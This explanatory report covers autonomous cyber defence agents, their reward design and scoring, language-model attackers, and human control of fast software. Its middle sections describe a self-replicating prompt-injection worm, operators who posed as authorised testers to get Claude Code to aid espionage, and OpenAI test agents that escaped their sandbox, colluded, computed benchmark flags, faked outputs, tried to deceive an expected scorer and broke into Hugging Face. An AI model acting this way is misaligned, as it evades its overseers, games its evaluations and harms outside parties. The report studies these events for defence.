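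*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, in which one agent defended a small factory network. The network's state is defined by which machines the attacker has found, broken into or taken over completely, and the defender observes only part of it. At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which combine a type of action with a target machine. It can inspect a machine, set up a decoy service, remove malware or restore the machine to a clean state. Removal fails if the attacker has taken full control, but restoring always works.

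The reward for each step is

*R* = −0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *r* − 10*i*

where *h* is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control and *s* the number of servers. The attacker always keeps one machine, hence the −1. *r* is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and *i* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the server that runs the factory. A perfect score is zero.

Restoring a machine therefore carries the same penalty as leaving an ordinary machine under the attacker's control for ten steps, or a server for one. Near the end of a game, an agent may score best by ignoring an infected machine, unless the attacker could reach a server from it. The organisers chose these penalties, and an agent trained on them learns to minimise them rather than to protect the factory.

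Training a defence agent takes many games. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) trains each agent for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps each. An untrained agent would make too many mistakes to be allowed to learn on a working network, so it has to be trained in a simulator.

### Winning methods in the early challenges

The second challenge used two active, scripted attackers. B-line knows the network and heads straight for the factory server. Meander explores the network, taking over every machine in one part before moving on. The table gives the midpoints of the 95% confidence intervals for three entries in 100-step games. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard training method that changes the policy in small steps.

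| Entry | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical PPO with hand-written rules | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Ensemble of PPO agents | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| Single PPO agent | −17.2 | −22.9 |

A hierarchical agent first identifies the attacker it faces, then hands control to a defender trained against that attacker. Kiely and colleagues found this the most capable approach, although the ensemble did better against the B-line attacker. The hierarchical approach suits contests where entrants know the attackers beforehand. Against a new attacker, the agent could only choose a defender trained against a different one.

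*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the winners of the first challenge, claims that on average the attacker never compromised the operational server. It infers this from the agent's average loss, which was always below 10 points, the penalty for each step the server is compromised. But the average loss against B-line over 100 steps was 8.09 points, which could also result from the attacker compromising the server for one step in up to 80% of games.

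### The fourth challenge

The fourth challenge, held in 2024, was much harder. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, five agents shared the defence of a military base, and some could exchange messages of only eight bits. Each part of the network had one to six servers and three to ten user machines, with the numbers chosen at random for each game. Actions took several steps to complete. Simulated users set off false alarms and occasionally opened phishing e-mails, and the defenders lost points whenever a user couldn't work.

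The top four entries in the competition relied on hand-written rules. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the fifth-place entry, the best that did not. The entry represents the network as a graph of machines and connections, so the same policy works on networks of different sizes.

### Isolate a machine or keep it running?

The rules of the fourth challenge assign points to the outcomes of a choice that a military agent would face when an alert suggests that an attacker controls a machine in a zone whose mission is under way. The defenders lose 10 points each time the user fails to do local work there, and another 10 each time the attacker disrupts the machine. Each disruption takes two steps, so the defenders lose 5 points a step if it is continuous.

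The agents can't isolate a single machine, but restoring one has a similar effect because it puts the machine out of use for five steps. If the user tries to work in one step out of three, the agent loses about 17 points, plus one point for the restore itself. The agent can instead spend two steps analysing the machine first.

| Choice | Cost if the attacker is there | Cost if the alert is false |
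|---|---|---|
| Restore at once | 18 | 18 |
| Analyse, then restore if necessary | 28 | 0 |
| Leave it running for *n* more steps | 5*n* | 0 |

Restoring the machine immediately is better than analysing it first only if the chance that the attacker is on it exceeds 18/28, or about 64%. Leaving the machine alone is better than analysing it only if fewer than six steps remain in the mission, because the penalty for the same failures falls to a tenth once the mission ends. The calculation assumes that the analysis is always right and that the attacker stays on one machine. If the attacker could spread, the agent should act sooner.

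On a real vehicle, someone would have to set the agent's penalties according to how much each system matters at each stage of the mission. The agent would also need to know which stage it was in, perhaps without radio contact.

### What the scores measure

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran two learned defenders from the fourth challenge whose code was public. KEEP lost an average of 191 points a game and H-MARL Expert lost 131, close to their published scores. As a rough baseline, placeholder agents lose over 18,000 points in a two-game example from TTCP (2024).

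H-MARL Expert scores better mainly because it restores fewer machines, so its lead is little evidence of how well it stops attackers. Each restoration carries a one-point penalty that doesn't appear in the contest's reward tables. In paired games, this penalty accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders.

Chance also affects KEEP's scores, because it picks its actions partly at random. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 games differed by up to 15 points. The top two contest entries were less than 5 points apart, so if their scores varied as much as KEEP's, luck could have decided the winner. Retraining KEEP from scratch three times, with some faults in its training program repaired, gave average scores from −190 to −317.

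Rice and colleagues also tested a more aggressive version of the scripted attacker, which had the same actions but moved faster and concentrated on doing damage. Both defenders lost about six times as many points. Some of the extra loss was unavoidable, since a more destructive attacker does more damage against any defender. But adding a simple rule that used exact information about which machines the attacker held recovered 59% of the extra loss for KEEP and 67% for H-MARL Expert. Much of the extra loss was therefore preventable in principle, though no real defender has such complete information.

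Rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In a British project on military convoys, agents earn 5 points for each vehicle that delivers its cargo on time and 4 for each that delivers it late, however long the delay. An agent could hold the convoy back for days to avoid an attack and lose only one point per vehicle. The project's developers call these rewards relatively abstract and plan to refine them with the military.

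### Language models as defenders

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first study to combine language-model and learned agents in the fourth challenge. A language model doesn't need thousands of practice games before it can start. It can also give a reason for each action, which makes its choices easier to review, though the stated reason isn't always the real one.

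Large language models have the disadvantage of being slow. The contest allowed three hours for 100 games of 500 steps with five agents, or about 43 milliseconds per decision, including the time to run the simulator. A large language model often needs seconds. Many real attacks don't require such fast decisions. Rice and colleagues say that an intrusion moves between machines in minutes, so a delay of a few seconds may be acceptable, though it would be too long against a worm as fast as Slammer.

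A quirk in the simulator makes scores difficult to compare. If an agent gives an order while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the order without an error message, but still deducts points if the order was a restore. The standard observations don't show whether the agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert have their own check for this, and switching it off lowers KEEP's score by about 100 points a game. A language-model defender without such a check could therefore score much worse than KEEP even if its judgement were just as good. Rice and colleagues examined five published comparisons on the fourth challenge, and none gave enough detail to make its scores comparable with the others.

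### Trials on real equipment

CybORG can also run on virtual machines, but *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) notes that this feature is closed source, so outside researchers can't easily use it to test agents trained in the simulator.

The best public account of a physical trial comes from the British programme behind the convoy project. Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, tested an agent called VIRA on a network of sensors, servers, laptops and a robot. During a real attack, VIRA blocked connections from the compromised machines to their targets, and the team judged its actions comparable to a human defender's. The trial shows that a learned agent can act on real equipment. But the published examples cover only three stages of an attack and include no success rate, so they provide little evidence of how reliable VIRA is.

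Miles and colleagues also report, as one of their main results, that learned agents outperformed rule-based defenders. In the test they describe, a learned agent beat rules written with an expert's help in about half of cases, which is closer to a draw than a win. Their better argument is that the agent quickly learned to use new defensive actions added to the simulator, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken too much work.

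Most of the programme's projects trained their agents on at most five network layouts or attackers, and the agents overfitted to them. The largest network its trained agents had successfully defended had about twenty machines. In an early test of a different method, agents trained on a network of nine machines won 88% of games on a network of fifty, but Miles and colleagues say this result needs confirming.

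Progress towards everyday use has been slow. Many companies let software isolate machines automatically, but this software follows fixed instructions. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in regular use that had learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

### Hazards of the agents themselves

An attacker can trick an agent into harming its own network. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad describe attackers who alter monitoring data so that automated defences overreact. In the restore-or-wait example, an attacker who kept faking convincing signs of a break-in could make the agent restore the same machine over and over. The agent would lose 18 points every five steps, about 70% of what it would lose if the attacker actually controlled the machine. In one of the British simulations, of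 a ship's control systems, the defenders still won over 95% of the time when a quarter of alerts went missing. But missing alerts are a different problem from false alarms, which Miles and colleagues say their projects still need to account for.

Agents also overreact without deception. By KEEP's own criterion, only 46% of its restores were correct. On a real network, the rest would have needlessly interrupted people's work.

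An agent that can delete software and reconfigure other systems is also a valuable target. Kott and colleagues expect malware to search for it, so they want it to hide. But hiding makes it look more like malware, and Théron and Kott warn that a computer's existing security software may stop or destroy an agent that isn't compatible with it. Learned agents can also interfere with each other. In the fourth challenge, one agent could block traffic that users in another agent's zone needed, and the agents' eight-bit messages left little room to explain why.

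Kott and colleagues propose that the agent take destructive actions only on the computer where it runs, and only within rules of engagement. They would also require it to assess the risks of such an action beforehand and to report enough data for a controller to judge whether it is still trustworthy. The controller can direct or modify the agent, but not during radio silence, so the limits have to be built in before the vehicle leaves.

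An override can fail even when the connection works. When Rice and colleagues had a supervising rule send corrections immediately to the two learned defenders, only 61% took effect on KEEP and 36% on H-MARL Expert, almost always because the agent was busy and the simulator dropped the order. When the rule waited until the agent was idle, 99% took effect. A real system should confirm or reject every order, so that a supervisor doesn't assume a dropped order took effect. VIRA can also recommend an action to an operator instead of carrying it out, and its blocks on individual connections are easier to undo than wiping a machine.

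## Attacks carried out by language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model reads each result before choosing its next command. Each decision costs money and can take seconds, which makes an agent far slower than a worm like Slammer.

A language-model agent can deal with obstacles its developer never thought of. The directory that blocked the Morris worm at Purdue might not have stopped an agent, which could have read the error message and picked another file name. Stuxnet's developers had to learn the layout of the Natanz plant beforehand, but an agent can explore a network after it gets in.

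### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full cyberattack simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time*. By May, a newer version of the model had completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

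Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is further evidence that the newer version is better.

The improvement may also have been small at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish three attempts in ten, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish six in ten. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these percentages are only illustrative.

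The ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. An agent that tries every possible way in and triggers many alerts can therefore score as well as a careful one. daily.dev reports that AISI itself cautions that the results apply to weakly defended systems. The results also provide little information about speed. The chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* plots the models' progress against the amount of text they processed, not the hours they took.

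### Prompts that copy themselves

Language models also allow a kind of worm that spreads as ordinary text. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail. If the instruction also tells the model to repeat the whole text in its reply, the reply can carry the attack to the recipient's assistant.

In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spreads through e-mail assistants that use language models. They built assistants that stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones when drafting replies. When an assistant looked up a message the researchers had planted, the model copied the message's text into the reply, along with private information from the user's mail. The worm ran only on the researchers' own test systems, with models that are now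 old.

How fast such a worm spreads depends on how often infected assistants send messages. Suppose an infected assistant sends 20 replies a day without asking its user, retrieves the planted message for a fifth of them, and copies it correctly half the time. If every recipient used a vulnerable assistant, the first would infect two others a day, and the number of infected assistants would double about every eight hours. If only one recipient in ten used one, the number would double about every three and a half days.

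Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that instructions could also pass between agents working together on a task. Defenders have an advantage because a prompt has to reproduce itself to spread, and software can detect the copy by comparing a model's input with its output. Cohen and colleagues built such a filter and reported that it caught every copy in their tests, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless messages. That rate may be too high for a company that handles thousands of messages a day. Users can also stop the spread by reading each reply before approving it.

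### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state. The operators got the model to help by posing as a security company carrying out authorised tests, and gave it small tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, including looking for flaws, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. The model sometimes returned passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

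Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it while closing accounts and warning the targets. The ten days are the company's response time and don't show how long a break-in took.

Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malicious files, that other defenders would need to check it. The report also did not explain how Anthropic had measured the model's share of the work. The first version gave the model's speed as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic could see what the operators asked its model to do, so its account of the model's role deserves some trust. Outsiders have much less reason to rely on its attribution of the attacks to China or its account of what happened on the victims' networks.

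### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. It began during tests at OpenAI, and nobody had ordered it.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says that 198 of the tasks remain unsolved by any model and that many of these are probably impossible. The agents ran in closed environments (sandboxes) without internet access, but they could fetch software through a shared internal server called Artifactory.

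The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May 2026 an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and by 26 May agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that the company failed to act on.

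On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. As with the Morris worm, an overload drew attention to software that had been spreading unnoticed. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, erased their messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

Three outside researchers reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that an agent with an impossible task opened a new message board on 8 July by creating folders whose names were messages. Greenblatt adds in the same report that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, having worked out how to calculate the flags.

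The agents could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained them. But the paper describing ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

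Accounts differ on the purpose of the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Their evidence is better because they could read the reasoning the models wrote before acting, though such reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts.

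### Four days in July

The table combines the times given by OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside researchers. Those marked "about" are reconstructions.

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board | Action |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet | Action |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server return its own files | Action |
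| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | Action |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several groups of servers | Action |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once | – |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access; last recorded action at 14:14 | Detection and containment |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown AI agents | Disclosure |
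| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation of its own agents | Detection |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations; OpenAI begins to shut down the tests | Attribution and containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | Containment |

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's repost of extracts from the company's report, describes about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds. By comparison, a single machine infected with Slammer sent about 17,600 packets in under five seconds. The real number of actions was higher than the recovered total, because Hugging Face recovered them mainly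 from one outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base.

Most of the actions failed, but the agents needed only one route that worked. They went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access in less than seven hours. This is well under the 20 hours AISI allows a person for its cyber range, though the two networks are too different to compare closely.

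The agents had access to Hugging Face's systems for over 57 hours, from the first stolen files to the last recorded action, so people had time to intervene, unlike with Slammer. Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced warnings, but noze reports that none received a high enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. The busiest day was Saturday. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

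Hugging Face may also get too much credit for stopping the agents. By the time the company cut off access, many of them had been gone for a day and a half, including all eleven that the researchers identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but don't know what it was.

Attribution came a week after the attack ended. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, new activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

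### Seven hundred agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards.

The board had 53 active agents after three hours, so the number had doubled about every half hour, roughly as fast as Code Red spread. But three hours later it had only 76. Unlike a worm's victims, these agents were already running, and most came across the board while looking for ways to cheat.

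Agents shared their discoveries with hundreds of others. When one agent got files out of a Hugging Face server and a second confirmed the method, most agents on the board dropped their other projects. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established there joined the attack. They divided the work, and a few agents handed out assignments. They also developed simple rules, with words such as HOLD and VETO, to avoid interfering with one another.

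Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, even over a very long run. They also found duplicated work and conflicts, and the agents hadn't found a reliable way to fool the imagined scorer by 13 July. At least one agent refused to take part. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a paraphrase of that agent's reasoning, which called the uploaded datasets malicious.

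The three researchers behind these findings had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records of agents' actions, many of them millions of words long. They left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and couldn't rule out that these agents had misled them. At least 96 records contained outputs that the attacking agents had faked, though all the fakes the researchers found were small tests. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential material. The main sequence of events in the attack is more certain than the account of the agents' reasoning, because Hugging Face independently reconstructed much of that sequence from its own evidence.

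### Did attackers and defenders respond to each other?

The agents adapted to obstacles throughout. OpenAI's network blocked a direct connection to the internet, so they went through Artifactory, and when that route proved awkward, they used the outside computer. Many of their working environments were short-lived, and they rebuilt their tools in each new one.

The agents also got past a deliberate defence. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, but by 17:00 on 8 July agents in the new tests were communicating again, about 20 hours after the first of them had started. Their model had trained while the old board was in use, and OpenAI says that training had rewarded similar behaviour. The new agents hadn't seen OpenAI remove the old board, so they weren't reacting to its removal.

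Hugging Face used language models too. One model sorted the security warnings and helped to expose the attack. Others then analysed the recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The company could have avoided this delay by testing a model in advance.

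But the analysis looked back at what the attackers had already done, and people cut off the access. Some of the attacking agents noticed on 13 July that their credentials had stopped working. One attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait. Another told the board that the credential was dead. None of the published extracts shows an agent working out that a defender had acted and changing its plan in response. The machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge came closer to a real exchange between attacking and defending software, because they could analyze one another's patches and reuse one another's attacks.

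SANS, a security training organisation, recommends that defenders plant fake credentials and servers, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and tested what they could do before sharing them. A fake credential among them could have raised an alarm on 10 July, about 19 hours before the agents got any files out of Hugging Face's servers.

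OpenAI has also tried a defence that acts during an attack. In its Codex programming tool, a second model can review risky commands before they run and block them. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Because the records are fixed, the test can't show what the agents would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked them.

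## Human decisions, delegated authority and escalation

On 11 July 2026, the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents made 7,677 recorded moves. If each move had taken two minutes to judge, approving them all would have required about eleven people working around the clock. Nobody could approve each packet of a worm like Slammer. People can still control such software, but they have to decide before it acts, interrupt it while it runs, or deal with the results.

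### Where people can still decide

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" if a weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, and "on the loop" if it selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can intervene. The Arms Control Association's review of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, gives the US Navy's Aegis air defence system as an example of a weapon with a human on the loop. In its "auto-special" mode, Aegis launches missiles at anything it has identified as hostile unless the crew aborts the strike.

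The same machine can operate with or without a human making the decisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks.

People can also make decisions before they release software, by testing it and limiting its targets and actions. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September 2026 the Pentagon has required a person to approve every AI-generated change to security-critical code. Under that rule, a system like Mechanical Phish could write a patch within minutes but would have to wait for approval.

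| Time available | Approving moves | Watching and stopping | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds (Slammer) | Fails | Fails | Can work |
| Up to an hour or so (the start of ChainDrop) | Fails | Works only if someone is on duty and may act alone | Can work |
| Hours to days (Hugging Face) | Works for a few important decisions | Works if someone notices | Can work if the software can't get around them |
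| Months (Stuxnet) | Works if the operators can reach the software | Works if someone notices | May go out of date |

The operators behind GTG-1002 kept control by approving only a few decisions, which hardly slowed the model. Monitoring can fail even when there is plenty of time, as it did at Hugging Face. An order to stop also has to take effect. Rice and colleagues sent immediate corrections to one of their agents, and most of them did not take effect.

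Limits that people set beforehand are the only control that still works within seconds, but they depend on the situation staying as people expected. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it's unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. A list of approved network targets has the same weakness, because a provider may since have reassigned one of the addresses.

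Correcting mistakes afterwards is possible at any speed, but only for harm that people can undo.

### Relative speed in FlipIt

The game FlipIt shows how much an advantage in speed is worth. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server. A player takes control immediately by making a move, which is a break-in for the attacker and might be a software reinstall for the defender. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving.

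Suppose the defender reinstalls the server every day and the attacker breaks in once a week, each at regular intervals from a random starting time. On any given day, the attacker breaks in with probability 1/7 and then keeps the server for half a day on average. The attacker therefore holds it for 1/14 of the time, or about 7%.

If the attacker instead breaks in every hour, the defender regains the server once a day and loses it again after half an hour on average. The attacker holds it for 47/48 of the time, or about 98%. In general, if the defender moves *α*₀ times a day and the attacker *α*₁ times, the attacker's share is

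- *α*₁/(2*α*₀) if the attacker is slower
- 1 − *α*₀/(2*α*₁) if the attacker is faster

The share of time each player holds the server depends only on the ratio of their move rates. If both automate and move ten times as often, each holds the server for the same share of the time as before, but both need the resources for ten times as many moves.

A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the cost of moving. Suppose a reinstallation costs the defender the equivalent of one day of control and a break-in costs the attacker ten. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender moves every 20 days and the attacker every 200. The attacker then controls the server 5% of the time, which only just offsets the cost of the break-ins.

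Now suppose automation cuts the effort of a break-in to half a day. In the new equilibrium, the attacker moves every two days and the defender every four, so the attacker holds the server 75% of the time. The defender's 25% is barely enough to justify the reinstallations.

A defender can also make the attacker give up by moving more often than once every 2*k*₁ days, because each break-in then costs more than it earns on average. With the expensive break-ins, reinstalling slightly more often than every 20 days would be enough. With the cheap ones, the defender would have to reinstall more than once a day, which would cost more than the server is worth. Defenders therefore need moves that are cheap as well as fast, and Van Dijk and colleagues suggest using virtual machines, which are easy to reset to a clean copy.

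FlipIt assumes that every move succeeds and that there is only one resource, though *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) points out that real systems have several. An attacker who learns when the defender last moved can beat a regular schedule by breaking in right after each reinstallation, so the defender should vary the intervals at random. Time in control also doesn't measure damage. An attacker who holds a server 7% of the time has it for about 26 days a year, which is more than enough to copy or erase everything on it. Finally, a move in FlipIt never provokes a stronger one, so the game can't show how a conflict escalates.

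### The argument for a flash war

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other, and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon, asks whether weapons could interact in a similar way and cause a "flash war" that people struggle to control.

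A state that expects cyberattacks to finish within minutes may let its software retaliate without human approval.

The second is mistaken attribution. Attackers often work from other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did, so a counterattack on the apparent source can hit a bystander. A system that judged 10,000 incidents a year and blamed the wrong party in 0.1% of them would strike ten bystanders a year. An attacker could also provoke a strike on another state by making an attack appear to come from there.

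The third link is that two sets of rules can escalate even if neither seems aggressive, and neither side can predict this from its own rules alone. Suppose one side answers every attack with one 1.5 times as strong, and the other answers with 0.8 times what it received. The attacks grow by 20% with every full round, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, even though the second side always holds back. Mistakes in measuring damage have a similar effect. If both sides try to reply in exact proportion but overestimate the damage by 20%, each reply is 20% stronger than the last, and after 20 replies the attacks are 38 times as strong.

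The last condition is that people have no time to stop the exchange. At ten seconds per reply, those 20 replies take a little over three minutes. Scharre also asks how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

Rodriguez interviewed Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five incoming American nuclear missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. A program that retaliated whenever the warning system reported missiles would have launched a strike.

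### Testing the links

Nobody has documented a flash war between states. In *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value*, Maschmeyer (2021) notes that defence planners have worried about cyber war for three decades, but it has not happened. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be. Slammer and the 2010 crash show that software can cause widespread disruption at machine speed, but neither was a war.

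The speed of an attack is a good reason to block it automatically, but a much weaker reason to retaliate automatically, because a state can still punish the attacker or deter the next one a week later. The exception is an attack that can be stopped only by disabling the machines it comes from.

Preparation also limits how long an exchange could last. The Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* explains that hackers first have to get secret access to a target and take control of it. Software can strike back within seconds only at targets that someone has already broken into, or that share a flaw for which an exploit is ready. Each strike may also reveal that access to the victim, who can close it. An automatic exchange could therefore run out of targets after a few rounds.

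This protection is shrinking, though. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face within hours, which is still too slow for a three-minute exchange but much faster than the months Stuxnet's developers needed. A state could also collect access to many networks in peacetime.

States have often answered cyberattacks with restraint. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and the United States then imposed sanctions. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. But in May 2019, during a round of fighting in Gaza, Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using.

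Such a record wouldn't include secret retaliation. More importantly, the people who made these decisions all had time to think. Their decisions are good evidence that leaders don't want cyberattacks to escalate, and so a reason to expect them to be cautious about automatic retaliation, but little evidence of what would happen if a state had already handed the decision to software.

Lennart Maschmeyer makes the most systematic counterargument in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Drawing on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control are negatively correlated in cyber operations, so a gain in one tends to mean losses in the other two. According to the German podcast Percepticon, fast operations usually have small effects and are hard to control, while operations with severe effects, such as power cuts, are extremely slow and vulnerable to countermeasures.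 On this view, an exchange within minutes would probably do little damage.

Stuxnet fits the trilemma well, because it was precise but took years and did limited damage. NotPetya fits less neatly, because it was destructive and spread quickly inside companies, although its operators had little control over where it went. Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the theory's pessimism about the usefulness of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the trade-offs apply in every strategic context because all such operations rely on secret exploitation. He adds that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

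Even if Maschmeyer is right, the trilemma is only partly reassuring, because it concerns what an attacker can achieve on purpose. An operation can cause escalation by accident without achieving its aim. If fast operations are hard to control, they are also more likely to hit the wrong target. A short exchange that did little damage could still spread into a network that one side uses for nuclear warning or command. That side might mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike, and people could then start a war.

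A war fought entirely in networks within minutes seems unlikely. More plausibly, a brief automatic exchange would leave leaders with a crisis and misleading information about who started it.

### Who may delegate what

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security reports that in 2016 the United States called the phrase deliberately vague because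 the right level depends on the situation.

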